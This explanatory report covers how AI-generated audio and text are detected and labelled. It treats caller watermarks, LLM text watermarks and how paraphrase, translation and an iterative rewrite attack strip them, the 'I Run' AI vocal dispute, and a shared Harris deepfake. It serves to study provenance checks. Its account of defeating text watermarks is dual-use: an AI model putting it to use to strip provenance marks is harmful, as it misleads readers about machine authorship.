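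Some detectors make the opposite error and label genuine speech as fake. If the fakes in a training set sound worse than the genuine speech, the detector learns to treat poor sound as a sign of forgery. Müller and colleagues found that such detectors flagged all the re-recordings, including the genuine ones. Someone who recorded a real threat by holding one phone up to another would have their evidence dismissed as fake.

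### Marking the genuine caller

Another approach is to watermark the real voice instead of the cloned one. Rabhi and colleagues designed a watermark for telephone audio that carries one bit in every 40 milliseconds of speech. Their system recovers 98% of bits from clean audio and more than 90% after telephone distortions such as noise, filtering and compression. Even on clean audio, only 67% of messages arrive intact, so the system corrects errors and repeats failed messages.

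The two phones use this channel for a challenge and a response, based on a secret key that the two people exchanged earlier. A caller using a cloned voice can't answer the challenge without the key. Authentication succeeded 99.2% of the time on clean audio and more than 95% under distortion.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ties the watermark to the caller's mouth movements. The phone emits tones at 20,000 hertz and above, too high for most adults to hear, and its microphone picks up the reflections from the lips, jaw and cheeks. Ordinary calls don't carry ultrasound, so software converts the movements into a watermark in the audible speech, and the receiving phone checks that the movements match the speech. If someone plays a cloned voice into the phone, the movements are missing or don't match. The researchers recorded 22 speakers on eight phone models in four real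 environments.

Either system could protect a family or a bank's customers. But CallShield's exchange takes 63 seconds on average, longer than the whole Biden message, and an answering machine can't issue a challenge. The ultrasound system needs the same app on both phones. Voters who pick up a campaign call share neither a key nor an app with the caller, so a genuine message from the president would have gone unverified, just like the fake.

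## A watermarked paragraph that is read aloud, paraphrased, translated or retold

A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it can survive being read over the phone and typed out exactly, whereas a telephone line or a noisy room can destroy a watermark hidden in recorded speech. A text watermark cannot survive being retold in other words. Most edits and paraphrases remove only part of it.

### How a generator tilts its word choices

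A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and readers would hardly care which. Text watermarks hide their pattern in choices like this.

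The simplest method, called the green list, uses a secret key and the preceding token (a word or part of a word) to pick out a favoured part of the vocabulary. The same key and token always give the same list, and the software adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for each token on it. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses a bonus of 1.5, which multiplies a favoured token's odds against any token not on the list by about 4.5. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "overcast" is on the list, its probability rises from 50% to 82%. If the model is 99% sure of a word that isn't on the list, the probability drops only to about 96%, so the bonus rarely forces a bad choice. The list changes with every preceding token, so readers can't see the pattern.

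Google's method, SynthID-Text, instead chooses each token through a tournament, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. It gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, computed from the key and the last four tokens, and pairs the candidates off. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random. The winners are paired again with new scores until one is left, and that becomes the next token. The researchers generally used 30 rounds. Running all the matches would take more than a billion candidates, but software can calculate the winner's probabilities directly.

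With two candidates per match, the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Take a single round and a choice between two words, one of which has probability *p*. If that word scores 1 and the other scores 0, it wins unless both draws missed it, which gives 1 − (1 − *p*)². If the scores are the other way round, it wins only if both draws picked it, which gives *p*². The two cases are equally likely over all possible keys, and their average is

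*[1 − (1 − p)² + p²] / 2 = p*

When the scores are equal, the probability is still *p*. The green-list bonus, by contrast, changes a word's average probability. For example, a word with a 90% chance against a single rival averages about 82% across the two cases where only one of them is on the list.

This average, like the advertised false-positive rates, is taken over all possible keys, but a company uses only one. For a given key and context, the tournament does bias the choice of word, and if the bias is too strong, a user who asks the same question repeatedly gets less varied answers. OpenAI's textGrain sets a limit, called an entropy budget, on how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up. The title of *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) suggests that preserving this randomness makes the watermark harder to detect.

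### Google's trial and Anthropic's plan

To find out whether users noticed its text watermark, SynthID-Text, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up share of ratings differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down share by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model but were within chance. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on any of five measures, including correctness and helpfulness. Google has since watermarked Gemini's text.

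The trial is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy users. But it measured ratings inside the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the watermark survives when someone uses the text elsewhere.

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) explains that AI companies had until 2 December to bring older models into line with the Act. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that watermark their text. For six older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

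The detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and some companies that have to check their own output can apply for access. OpenAI also restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. An ordinary reader therefore cannot directly check a suspicious paragraph for either company's mark.

### Counting the favoured words

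A green-list detector recomputes the list at every position and counts how many tokens were on it. Suppose the list always contains half the vocabulary. Ordinary writing then hits it about half the time, like a series of coin tosses. If *g* of *T* words are favoured, the usual score is

*z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)*

The numerator is the number of favoured words above what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of heads in *T* tosses. In a 200-word paragraph with 140 favoured words, *z* = 40 / 7.07 = 5.7. About one in 130 million unmarked paragraphs would score that high.

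If someone rewrites half the paragraph, the 100 remaining words still include about 70 favoured ones, and the 100 new words include about 50 by chance. The total is 120 and *z* falls to 2.8, a score that about 3 in 1,000 unmarked paragraphs would reach. That might justify a second look at one document, but it is too weak for bulk screening.

This calculation assumes that the rewritten half is one continuous block. Scattered changes do more harm, because replacing a word also changes the list for whatever comes next. With a one-token context, a position keeps its mark only if both the word and its predecessor are unchanged. If someone replaces half the words at random, that is true of only a quarter of positions. With SynthID-Text's four-token context, five words in a row have to survive, which leaves one position in 32. SynthID-Text uses a different score, but the same arithmetic gives an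 idea of the effect:

| What happens to the 200 words | Positions that keep the mark | Favoured words expected | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, or read aloud and typed out exactly | 200 | 140 | 5.7 |
| One half rewritten as a block | 100 | 120 | 2.8 |
| Half replaced at random, one-token context | 50 | 110 | 1.4 |
| Half replaced at random, four-token context | 6 | 101 | 0.2 |
| Retold in new words | 0 | 100 | 0 |

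A watermark pattern that depends on only one preceding word repeats often, which makes it easier for outsiders to learn and more likely to distort the text. Designers therefore don't automatically choose the shortest context.

The favoured share of 70% in this example is generous, because the model often has no real choice of word, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) marks only eight words in a 55-word sample paragraph as places where a similar word would have done. According to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026), OpenAI reports that its detector finds textGrain in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. (The European rules also refer to a length of 200 tokens.) If the scores behaved like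 *z*, those rates would correspond to averages of about 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 5.7 and 8.0 in the invented example. A real watermark therefore starts with much less margin, and does worse still on mathematics. In *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026), the French AI company Mistral reported detection rates of 91 to 95% for its new text watermark, at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%.

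Scores of 2.8 and 5.7 are very different evidence, but a user may see the same answer for both. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) found that Gemini returned only a yes or no, with no indication of confidence.

### Reading the words aloud

A text detector can check a watermarked paragraph that was read aloud, whether by a person or a synthetic voice, but it needs an accurate transcript. Detectors work on tokens, so even a missing comma or "10" typed as "ten" counts as a change. If one token in 20 comes out differently and the watermark uses a four-token context, about 77% of positions keep their mark and the score in the example falls from 5.7 to about 4.4. If one token in ten is wrong, 59% keep their mark and the score is about 3.3. A long speech read carefully from the script would leave plenty to detect, but one improvised around the script would leave much less.

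Watermarks are harder to detect in short messages. The 39-second New Hampshire robocall would be about 100 words at an ordinary speaking pace. If a chatbot had written the script, the transcript would have been shorter than any passage for which OpenAI reports a detection rate.

When a listener summarises the speech in their own words, the summary's watermark score is about zero. Longer summaries also score near zero, because they have no surplus of favoured words to accumulate. A verbatim quotation in the summary keeps its part of the pattern, but a sentence or two is too short to test.

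Anthropic remarks that once someone has replaced every word, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point about authorship, but it matters less if the paragraph was a false story that a chatbot invented, because the retelling spreads the same story.

### Tests of editing and paraphrase

In the most recent test, from November 2026, *Detecting Is Not Counting* (2026) had a language model reword selected sentences in 200 watermarked documents. The rewriting model ran on a separate machine that never held the key. The researchers calculated a lower limit, at 95% confidence, on how many words in a document matched the key because of the watermark. This limit averaged 156.1 words before editing, 123.4 after the model reworded a smaller share of the sentences, and 96.2 after it reworded a larger share. Much of the signal survived because much of the text was unchanged.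 The test used one key and one rewriting model, from the same family as the model that wrote the documents.

OpenAI's October figures for textGrain are much less encouraging. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese-language news report that includes an interview with the first author of OpenAI's paper, gives the results for 400-token texts. The detector found 92% of them unedited, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after synonyms replaced 25%. If the detector's scores are again treated as *z*-scores, these rates correspond to averages of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. Changing a tenth of the words therefore removed about a quarter of the signal, and changing a quarter removed nearly two-thirds, roughly as expected if each swap also spoiled the next two tokens.

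Another October paper, *ByteMark* (2026), reports results that seem to contradict these but are closer to them than they look. Green-list and SynthID detectors kept an AUC above 0.95 after random deletion of 15% of the words, or insertion of the same proportion of random tokens. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. *ByteMark* itself warns that a high AUC does not guarantee a high detection rate at a fixed threshold. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only 50% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

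Some researchers have tried to make the mark depend on meaning instead of individual words. SemStamp, for example, uses a key to favour some regions of a map of sentence meanings, and the generator keeps producing sentences until one lands in a favoured region. A light rewording should leave a sentence in the same region. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (August 2026) gives an example of a rewrite that evades detection. It reworded, reordered and re-divided the sentences of a passage, keeping 96.7% of the content by the researchers' measure, and the score dropped below the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The example was chosen to illustrate a successful attack, so it shows only that such rewrites exist.

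The worst result comes from *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026). Paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the researchers had first detected SynthID, and from every text marked with two green-list methods. The paper concludes that a court could expect to detect between 0% and 0.3% of such texts. That figure is probably too low for the watermarks companies now use. The researchers tested an open-source version of SynthID that found only about 20% of marked texts even before paraphrasing, compared with the 80 to 95% that OpenAI reports for its own system. Texts that barely pass a detection threshold can fall below it after small changes. The same paper cites 2025 results in which SynthID detection fell to 49.8% after paraphrase and 23.2% after translation, which seem more plausible as a general guide.

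There is less evidence about rewriting by people. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) looked for marked passages inside mixed documents and found that performance dropped as the share of human edits rose from 10% to 25%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who introduced the green list, had earlier found that the mark could survive both human and machine paraphrase, according to Adobe Experience League's *The AI watermark paradox*. But paraphrasing diluted the mark, so confident detection sometimes needed much more text.

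Paraphrasing dilutes a watermark, so a detector needs more text to find it. If a share *s* of a text's *T* words are ones the watermark favours, the detection score is *z* = (2*s* − 1) × √*T*. A text with 70% favoured words reaches a score of 4 at 100 words. If paraphrasing lowers the share to 60%, it takes 400 words, and at 55% it takes 1,600. A paraphrased book might therefore still be detectable when a paraphrased email isn't.

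*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports user complaints that Claude's watermark is trivial to remove and that it is impossible to remove. Either can be true, depending on how long the text is and how thoroughly someone rewrites it.

### Translation, and rewriting by another chatbot

Translation replaces every token, so almost nothing of the original pattern is left to detect. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) tried translating marked text, paraphrasing the translation and then translating it back into the original language. Every watermark it tested was vulnerable to at least some of these attacks, including XSIR, which did better than others across languages.

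If a chatbot does the translating, though, its watermark goes into the new text. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry Claude's mark, since Claude chooses every word. Rewriting an OpenAI paragraph with Claude would therefore probably remove OpenAI's mark and add Anthropic's. A checker with only OpenAI's detector would find nothing, while one with both detectors could still tell that an AI system was involved. As more companies mark their output, rewriting with a mainstream assistant will often replace one mark with another, but rewriting by hand or with an open model that adds no watermark will leave no mark.

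The same process also watermarks human work. If a novelist writes a chapter in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the English version will carry a strong watermark even though the novelist invented all of it. Proofreading by Claude leaves little or no watermark, because nearly all the words are still the writer's. Anthropic acknowledges that its detector can't tell a text that Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. A teacher or publisher who treats a positive result as proof of authorship will sometimes wrongly accuse someone.

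### Why no watermark can withstand every rewrite

Better designs could improve these numbers, but there is a theoretical limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without noticeably reducing the output's quality. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the company keeps its key and detector secret.

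They assume that an attacker who sees a prompt and two answers can tell whether one answer is at least as good as the other. They also assume that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes in a row can reach practically any good answer to the prompt.

The attacker makes a small change to the watermarked answer, such as replacing a few words, and keeps the change only if the result is at least as good as the original answer. After many repetitions, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers. A detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small proportion of good answers, so the final text is almost certainly unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermark the company uses.

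Zhang and colleagues tested this on text from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. A much smaller model suggested replacement words and other models judged the quality:

| Watermark | Average *z* before | Average *z* after | Quality change (scale −1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (KGW) | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

All three final scores are below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack and rated the originals only slightly better. However, the quality figures include only examples where the attack succeeded, so they may slightly overstate how well it preserves quality.

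The assumption about judging quality is hard to dispute. An attacker can ask the watermarked model to grade the answers, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a model good enough to write a good answer can usually recognise one. Better models make this easier. The assumption about small changes is less certain, because in some texts changing one word means changing others. Replacing a word in a rhymed poem, for example, can spoil another line. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use a model to rework the surrounding text after each change. The attack fails when there is only one good answer, as with some mathematical problems, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway.

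The attack in the proof can also change the text's meaning. That doesn't matter to a student who wants an unmarked essay, since any essay that would get the same grade will do. But someone who wants to spread a particular false story has to keep the story, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an unmarked version of it exists, although the paraphrase results suggest that one is usually easy to find.

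Zhang and colleagues still see uses for what they call weak watermarks, which have to withstand only a specified set of changes, at minimum plain copying. These can make large-scale deception harder and help AI companies keep machine-written text out of their training data. Most people who copy a chatbot's answer into an email aren't running a thousand-step attack, so the figures on ordinary editing are more relevant to them than the theorem.

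### Searching the provider's own logs

A company could also identify its text without a watermark, by storing everything its models write and searching that record. Dathathri and colleagues describe this retrieval approach as an alternative to SynthID-Text. To search by meaning, software can convert each stored answer and the passage under investigation into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. If the closest stored answer is close enough, the company reports a match.

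Searching a log of stored answers should work well in cases where word counting fails. A paraphrase or an accurate translation keeps the meaning, so it should still be close to the original answer in the log. A detailed retelling might also be close enough if it preserved the names, numbers and order of events. A one-sentence summary would probably match too many stored answers for the search to be useful. The student who replaced the essay with a different one would escape this method as well.

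The privacy risk is considerable. Dathathri and colleagues point out that the company has to store and access all interactions with its models, and people tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and their employers. A court could demand the records or a thief could steal them. Even a search tool that answered only yes or no could leak information, because somebody who had found a private letter could check whether the writer had drafted it with a chatbot. Keeping the lists of numbers and deleting the text would reduce the exposure, but the numbers still reflect what each conversation was about. Watermarking does not require such an archive. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or a chat, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a mark.

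False matches increase with the size of the log, as they do with fingerprint databases. With a billion stored answers, a false-match rate of one in 100 billion per comparison would still produce a wrong match for about 1% of human texts, and large assistants produce far more than a billion answers. The errors would also be more common for conventional writing. People tend to explain photosynthesis or decline a wedding invitation in similar ways, so a pupil who writes a conventional paragraph without help may come close to thousands of stored answers, while an unusual paragraph is less likely to match any.

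A search could correctly match a text to the log and still misidentify who wrote it. If a thousand people ask a chatbot to summarise a newspaper article, the log will hold many texts with the same meaning, and a search would report the journalist's original as AI-made. Comparing dates would solve this for an article with a reliable publication time, because the original is older than the first stored summary. It would not help a writer who asked a chatbot to polish an unpublished draft and later published the draft without the chatbot's changes, since the polished version would be in the log first.

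## The song "I Run", sung again by a human after its AI vocal was withdrawn

In November 2025, the British dance act Haven re-released "I Run" with a human singer in place of the AI-processed vocal, and the new version became a hit that month.

### How the first version came down

Haven is the producer Harrison Walker, working with Jacob Donaghue, who also records as Waypoint. They posted clips of "I Run" on TikTok in October 2025 and, by most accounts, released it on 29 October. Many listeners thought the singer was the British R&B artist Jorja Smith, who said on TikTok that she wasn't on the track. Haven had used her name as a hashtag, which a spokesperson for the act later described as "just embracing that it does sound like her", according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025). The song reached number 11 on Spotify's US chart, and its American streams rose from about 290,000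 over four days to more than 3.5 million over the same days a week later.

Accounts of how Haven made the vocal differ. Rova's *The internet thinks this viral TikTok song is AI-generated* reports that Walker first described it as his own voice "run through layers of processing and filtering". He then acknowledged using Suno, an AI music generator, to transform "solely my voice". But Beck (2025), in *The music industry is getting used to AI*, also reports that Walker got the vocals by asking Suno for "soulful vocal samples", which sounds more like generating a new performance than converting an existing one. Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race says Jorja Smith's label* combines the two accounts, reporting that Walker sang the part and then prompted Suno to rework it in a soulful style.

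Smith's label, FAMM, believes that AI also wrote the words and melody. *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* (Townsend, 2025) reports that Walker posted what appeared to be a clip of an original stem, one of the separate tracks that make up a mix. A stem of Walker singing would support the claim that a person performed the part before Suno changed it, but not the claim that a person composed it.

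Smith's distributor, the Orchard, and two record industry bodies sent takedown notices, and the main streaming services had removed the song by mid-November. Spotify cited its policy against impersonating artists. The company that compiles the UK charts suspended the track because of the notices, explaining that it excludes recordings it believes may infringe someone's rights. Songfacts' *I Run*, which quotes that explanation, says the song was absent from the American charts because Billboard found it was AI-generated. That reason is probably wrong, because Complex attributes Billboard's decision to "dozens" of takedown notices, and Billboard's R&B charts included an entirely AI-generated singer, Xania Monet, in the same month.

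Listeners thought they recognised a singer's voice, but she denied it was hers, and her representatives complained. Nobody involved has publicly credited a watermark or a manifest with exposing the vocal as AI-generated. An AI imitation of an unknown singer would probably have stayed online.

### The version with Kaitlin Aragon

While the original was being withdrawn, Kaitlin Aragon, a singer from Phoenix, posted an unaccompanied cover that got more than 700,000 likes on TikTok. Haven asked her to sing on a new recording, which was on streaming services by 21 November. Haven's representatives had also asked Smith to appear on a remix. FAMM ignored the request, which it saw as an attempt to "legitimise the track", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith's label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track*.

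The new version did better on most charts that listed both:

| Chart | Original, highest position | Aragon version, highest position |
|---|---|---|
| UK singles | 56 | 9 |
| UK dance | 8 | 1 |
| UK independent | 27 | 3 |
| Australia singles | 8 | 9 |
| US dance/electronic songs | 8 | 4 |

The comparison is unfair to the original, which was heading for the UK top ten when the chart company suspended it. Still, the new recording topped the American dance airplay chart and has gone gold in Britain, which requires 400,000 sales or the equivalent in streams.

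FAMM maintains that the Aragon version infringes too. Its complaint has two parts, and re-recording deals with only the first, which is about Smith's voice. According to Complete Music Update, most countries would probably treat an imitated voice under the performer's publicity or personality rights. Britain has no such rights, but Smith could argue "passing off", meaning that Haven misled the public into thinking it was selling her record. Aragon sings in her own voice under her own name, so this argument now applies mainly to how the song became famous.

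The second part is about the composition. If FAMM can show that AI wrote the words and melody, it wants a share of the royalties, divided among Smith's songwriting partners according to how much of her catalogue they wrote. This is unusual because a copyright claim over a song normally identifies an earlier song that somebody copied, whereas FAMM's theory is that the generator learned from Smith's whole catalogue. To prove it, the label would have to show both that Suno composed the song and that Smith's music was in the training data, which neither recording can establish.

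The dispute appears to be unresolved. The law firm CMS (2026) described the royalty claim as still open in January, and there seems to have been no public announcement of a lawsuit or settlement since. By February the American station Hits 1 Radio was introducing Haven and Aragon with the words "Nope, it's not AI", in *HAVEN. & Kaitlin Aragon on "I Run", Getting To Know Them Better* (2026). That is a fair description of the singing, but it is still unsettled whether AI was used to write the song.

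### What a check could find in each recording

Suno said in 2024 that it had developed an inaudible watermark for its output. If the original vocal had that mark, Suno could look for it, although Haven had since chopped up the vocal and mixed it with synthesisers and drums. A forensic detector could look for traces of synthesis, such as the small, regularly spaced peaks that some generators leave in the frequency spectrum. The detector would probably work better on the vocal stem than on the finished mix, where the drums cover many of these traces.

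A positive result would show that Suno had produced the sound of the voice, but it would look much the same whether Suno had invented the whole performance or put a new voice on top of Walker's singing. The check therefore can't show whether Haven's account or FAMM's is right, even when it works perfectly.

A check of the vocal on the Aragon version should find no AI mark, because it is a recording of a person singing. Any Suno sounds that Haven kept in the backing could still carry a mark, but Walker says the AI processing was only on the voice. A Content Credentials manifest would not help either. It can list the earlier files that went into a new one, but a singer who learns a song by ear uses no file from the old recording, so somebody would have to enter the history by hand.

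The words are the only thing that could carry a watermark from one version to the other, since Aragon sings the same lyrics. Suppose a chatbot with a text watermark had written them. Beck describes the song as centred on a single verse, so assume it has 60 different words. Repeating a line adds no new evidence, because the same words in the same order always give the same score. If the average score is 3.2 for 200 words, as OpenAI's detection rate for its own watermark implies, the score for 60 words would be

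*3.2 × √(60 / 200) ≈ 1.75*

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a text needs a score of about 2.33 to count as marked, so the detector would catch only about 28% of such lyrics. This assumes that the transcript is perfect and that the writer changed nothing to fit the tune.

### Recognising the tune

Software can easily identify the two versions as the same song. The usual audio fingerprint is poorly suited to this because it matches a particular recording by its pattern of strong frequencies over time. It might link the two versions if Haven reused the backing track, but it would miss Aragon's unaccompanied cover.

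Melody matching ignores the sound of the voice and compares the steps between notes. A singer who goes from A up to C, up to D and back to C moves by +3, +2 and −2 semitones. Another singer who sings D, F, G, F moves by the same steps. The software extracts the main melody from each recording, converts it into steps, and looks for long runs that match, allowing for a few wrong notes and changes of speed.

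Cover-song identification compares the harmony as well. One common method divides a recording into beats and measures how much energy each beat has in each of the twelve notes of the scale, adding the octaves together. This discards most of the difference between a man and a woman singing, or a synthesiser and a guitar. The software then compares every beat of one recording with every beat of the other. A shared passage appears as a diagonal line of close matches, even if the new version has an extra chorus or a slower tempo. To allow for a change of key, the software repeats the comparison with the notes shifted by each of the twelve possible amounts. Newer systems train a neural network to place versions of one song close together and different songs far apart.

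These methods also produce false matches. Trying twelve keys gives an unrelated song twelve chances to match, and thousands of pop songs share a handful of chord sequences. A match on a long melody is much stronger evidence than a match on four chords.

But a correct match shows only that two recordings share a composition. To learn whether AI wrote it, the checker would need to search a database of AI compositions. The operator of a music generator could build one by storing the melody of everything the generator produces, and an unaccompanied cover would then match the stored melody.

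Even a search of Suno's outputs might fail with "I Run". If Walker sang his own melody into Suno, the output would contain that melody, and the search would report a match for a tune that a human had written. Suno would have to record what each user uploaded as well as what it generated. With both records, it could probably settle most of the argument between Haven and FAMM quickly. Without them, a match would not show who wrote the tune, which is also the problem with searching a chatbot's logs.

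### The Glasgow Wonka script

Spoken performance has no tune to match, as a children's event in Glasgow illustrates. On 24 February 2024, families who had paid up to £35 a ticket for "Willy's Chocolate Experience" found a sparsely decorated warehouse. The organisers had advertised the event with lavish AI-generated pictures, and they closed it the same day.

Paul Connell, one of the actors hired to play Wonka, told reporters that the organisers had given him 15 pages of "AI-generated gibberish" to learn. The script featured a villain called the Unknown, an evil chocolate maker who lived in the walls. Connell was supposed to defeat the Unknown with a vacuum cleaner, but there wasn't one, so the organisers told him to improvise.

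Misspelt phrases like "cartchy tuns" revealed that the advertisements were AI-generated. Parents listening to Connell had no similar clue, because he was a person in a costume and odd lines are normal in a children's show. The public learned about the script from the actors.

Chatbots did not generally watermark their text at the time, but a watermark would have been easiest to detect in the document itself, since 15 pages are far more than a detector needs. A recording of the show would have been much weaker evidence, because actors forget lines and depart from the script to answer children.

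The families were complaining about the event, and would have done so even if a person had written the script. The actors had a clearer interest in knowing where the script came from, because they were putting their faces and reputations behind it.

### What should count as AI-generated

A performance can combine human and machine work in several ways, and one label for the whole hides the difference:

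| Performance | Who wrote it | Who performs it | Could a check of the sound find AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I Run", original | Walker, or AI according to FAMM | Walker's voice, changed by Suno | Yes |
| "I Run", Aragon version | The same | Aragon | Not in the vocal |
| Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" | Humans | AI vocals and drums | Yes |
| "Through My Soul", original | Apparently AI | AI | Yes |
| "Through My Soul", live version | Apparently AI | Human musicians | No |
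| Wonka script | AI, according to an actor | Actors | No |

"Through My Soul" was re-performed more openly than "I Run". It is credited to Enlly Blue, a singer who does not exist, and had passed 11 million views on YouTube by June 2026. ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026) reports that the composer Adrian Younge recorded it with a live band and the vocalist Loren Oden in response to the machine-made original. The same article covers Played by Humans, a tool that scans tracks for AI audio traces and gives a stamp to those that pass. Younge's version should pass, even though the song itself was AI-generated.

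Record companies have mostly defined AI music by how the recording was made. In July 2026 the industry's international body, IFPI, and allies including the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA announced two voluntary labels in *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026). According to Smithsonian magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here*, "AI-generated" means that AI made all or the primary portion of a recording's creative elements, including a lead vocal, while "AI-assisted" means that humans substantially created it but used AI for some expressive elements. An AI melody sung by a person doesn't fit neatly into either category. FAMM wants AI material labelled so that the public can choose whether to listen to it.

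Charts have moved from withholding disputed songs to excluding AI-generated ones. Sweden's official chart barred a partly AI-made hit in January 2026 (Milmo, 2026, *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts*). Principles that IFPI announced on 30 July 2026 require a recording to be "substantially human made" and any AI service used to be lawful and authorised (IFPI, 2026).

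Australia's industry association adopted its version of the rule in August. ARIA (2026) excludes wholly AI-generated tracks, can remove them retrospectively, and lets artists contest a decision with evidence. Under ARIA's published definition, an AI-generated lead vocal makes a track ineligible, whatever human mixing follows. That seems to exclude recordings like Fawaz's cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", a song written by humans, which reached fourth place on two Australian charts in July. The eligibility of the original "I Run", which an Australian chart counted in 2025, would depend on whether a converted human vocal is considered AI-generated.

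An AI-written song with a human singer is harder to classify. It would have the human performance that ARIA wants at the centre of a recording. But ARIA also looks for human creative input as "the primary driver of the work" (quoted in Information Age's *ARIA bans AI-generated music from Australian charts*), and a machine-written tune and lyric could fail that test. In the same article, Catherine Strong, a sociologist of popular music, points out that the system depends on self-reporting and that detection keeps getting harder. Once a human has re-performed a song, there is little besides self-reporting to show that AI wrote it.

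**Streaming services** treat impersonation and AI use as separate matters. Spotify removed the original "I Run" for impersonation, a reason that did not apply to the re-sung version. Apple Music comes closest to separating the contributions to a song. Its recording and composition tags distinguish AI-made recordings from AI-written lyrics, and one track can have both, according to MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting*. If FAMM were right about the lyrics, Aragon's version would get only the composition tag. Apple lets labels and distributors decide what qualifies.

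Performers disagree among themselves. Aragon called singing on the track "a dream come true". Kid Rock defends using Suno for choir and orchestral passages on an album but says it did not write the songs (International Business Times UK, *Kid Rock Says He Used AI on Upcoming Album 'Halfway 2 Jesus'*, 2026). FAMM alleges the opposite division of labour for "I Run", and the label "AI-assisted", applied loosely, would cover both.

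The songwriting credits seem the right place to disclose AI's part in a re-performed song, since songwriters normally get a credit even if few listeners read it. A note there would also avoid misleading people about Aragon's singing, as an "AI-generated" badge on her recording would. There is still a reasonable case for not labelling re-performed work at all, because audiences accept songs by writers they have never heard of, and a singer who chooses a song takes some responsibility for it. The European labelling rules also require less of evidently artistic work.

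Credits also have a practical advantage over signals in the audio, because the music industry gives each composition its own identification code, separate from the codes for its recordings. If the disclosure is in the composition's record, it applies to every cover, and melody matching can find that record when a performer omits the credit. This works much like a soft binding, with the tune as the identifier. Spoken scripts have no comparable register, so audiences depend on the programme notes or the actors for the disclosure.

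The original declaration is the weak point. Beck reports that ASCAP and BMI, the American organisations that collect songwriters' performance royalties, register partly AI-generated songs but not fully generated ones. A songwriter who admits that AI wrote the whole song would therefore lose those royalties, and nothing in a human singer's recording would contradict a songwriter who doesn't admit it.

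## AI images and videos posted or reposted by famous accounts

Many people who post AI content on social media say in a caption or with the platform's label that it is AI-made. This disclosure is often missing when someone with a bigger audience shares the content. In July 2024, this happened to a video that imitated Kamala Harris, then the US vice president and likely Democratic presidential candidate.

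### The Harris parody that Elon Musk shared

Chris Kohls, who posts political videos as Mr Reagan, took footage from one of Harris's real campaign advertisements and replaced the narration with a synthetic copy of her voice. The voice called Harris "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody in its title. On 26 July Elon Musk, who owns X and had recently endorsed Donald Trump, shared it with the comment "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, but did not mention that it was a parody. Viewers had to click through to Kohls's post to see the label. Within days X's counter showed more than 123 million views.

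It's unclear how many people the video fooled. One person can account for several views, and the script was absurd enough that many viewers must have got the joke. But the voice was a good imitation and the pictures came from a real advertisement, so somebody half listening had few clues that it was fake.

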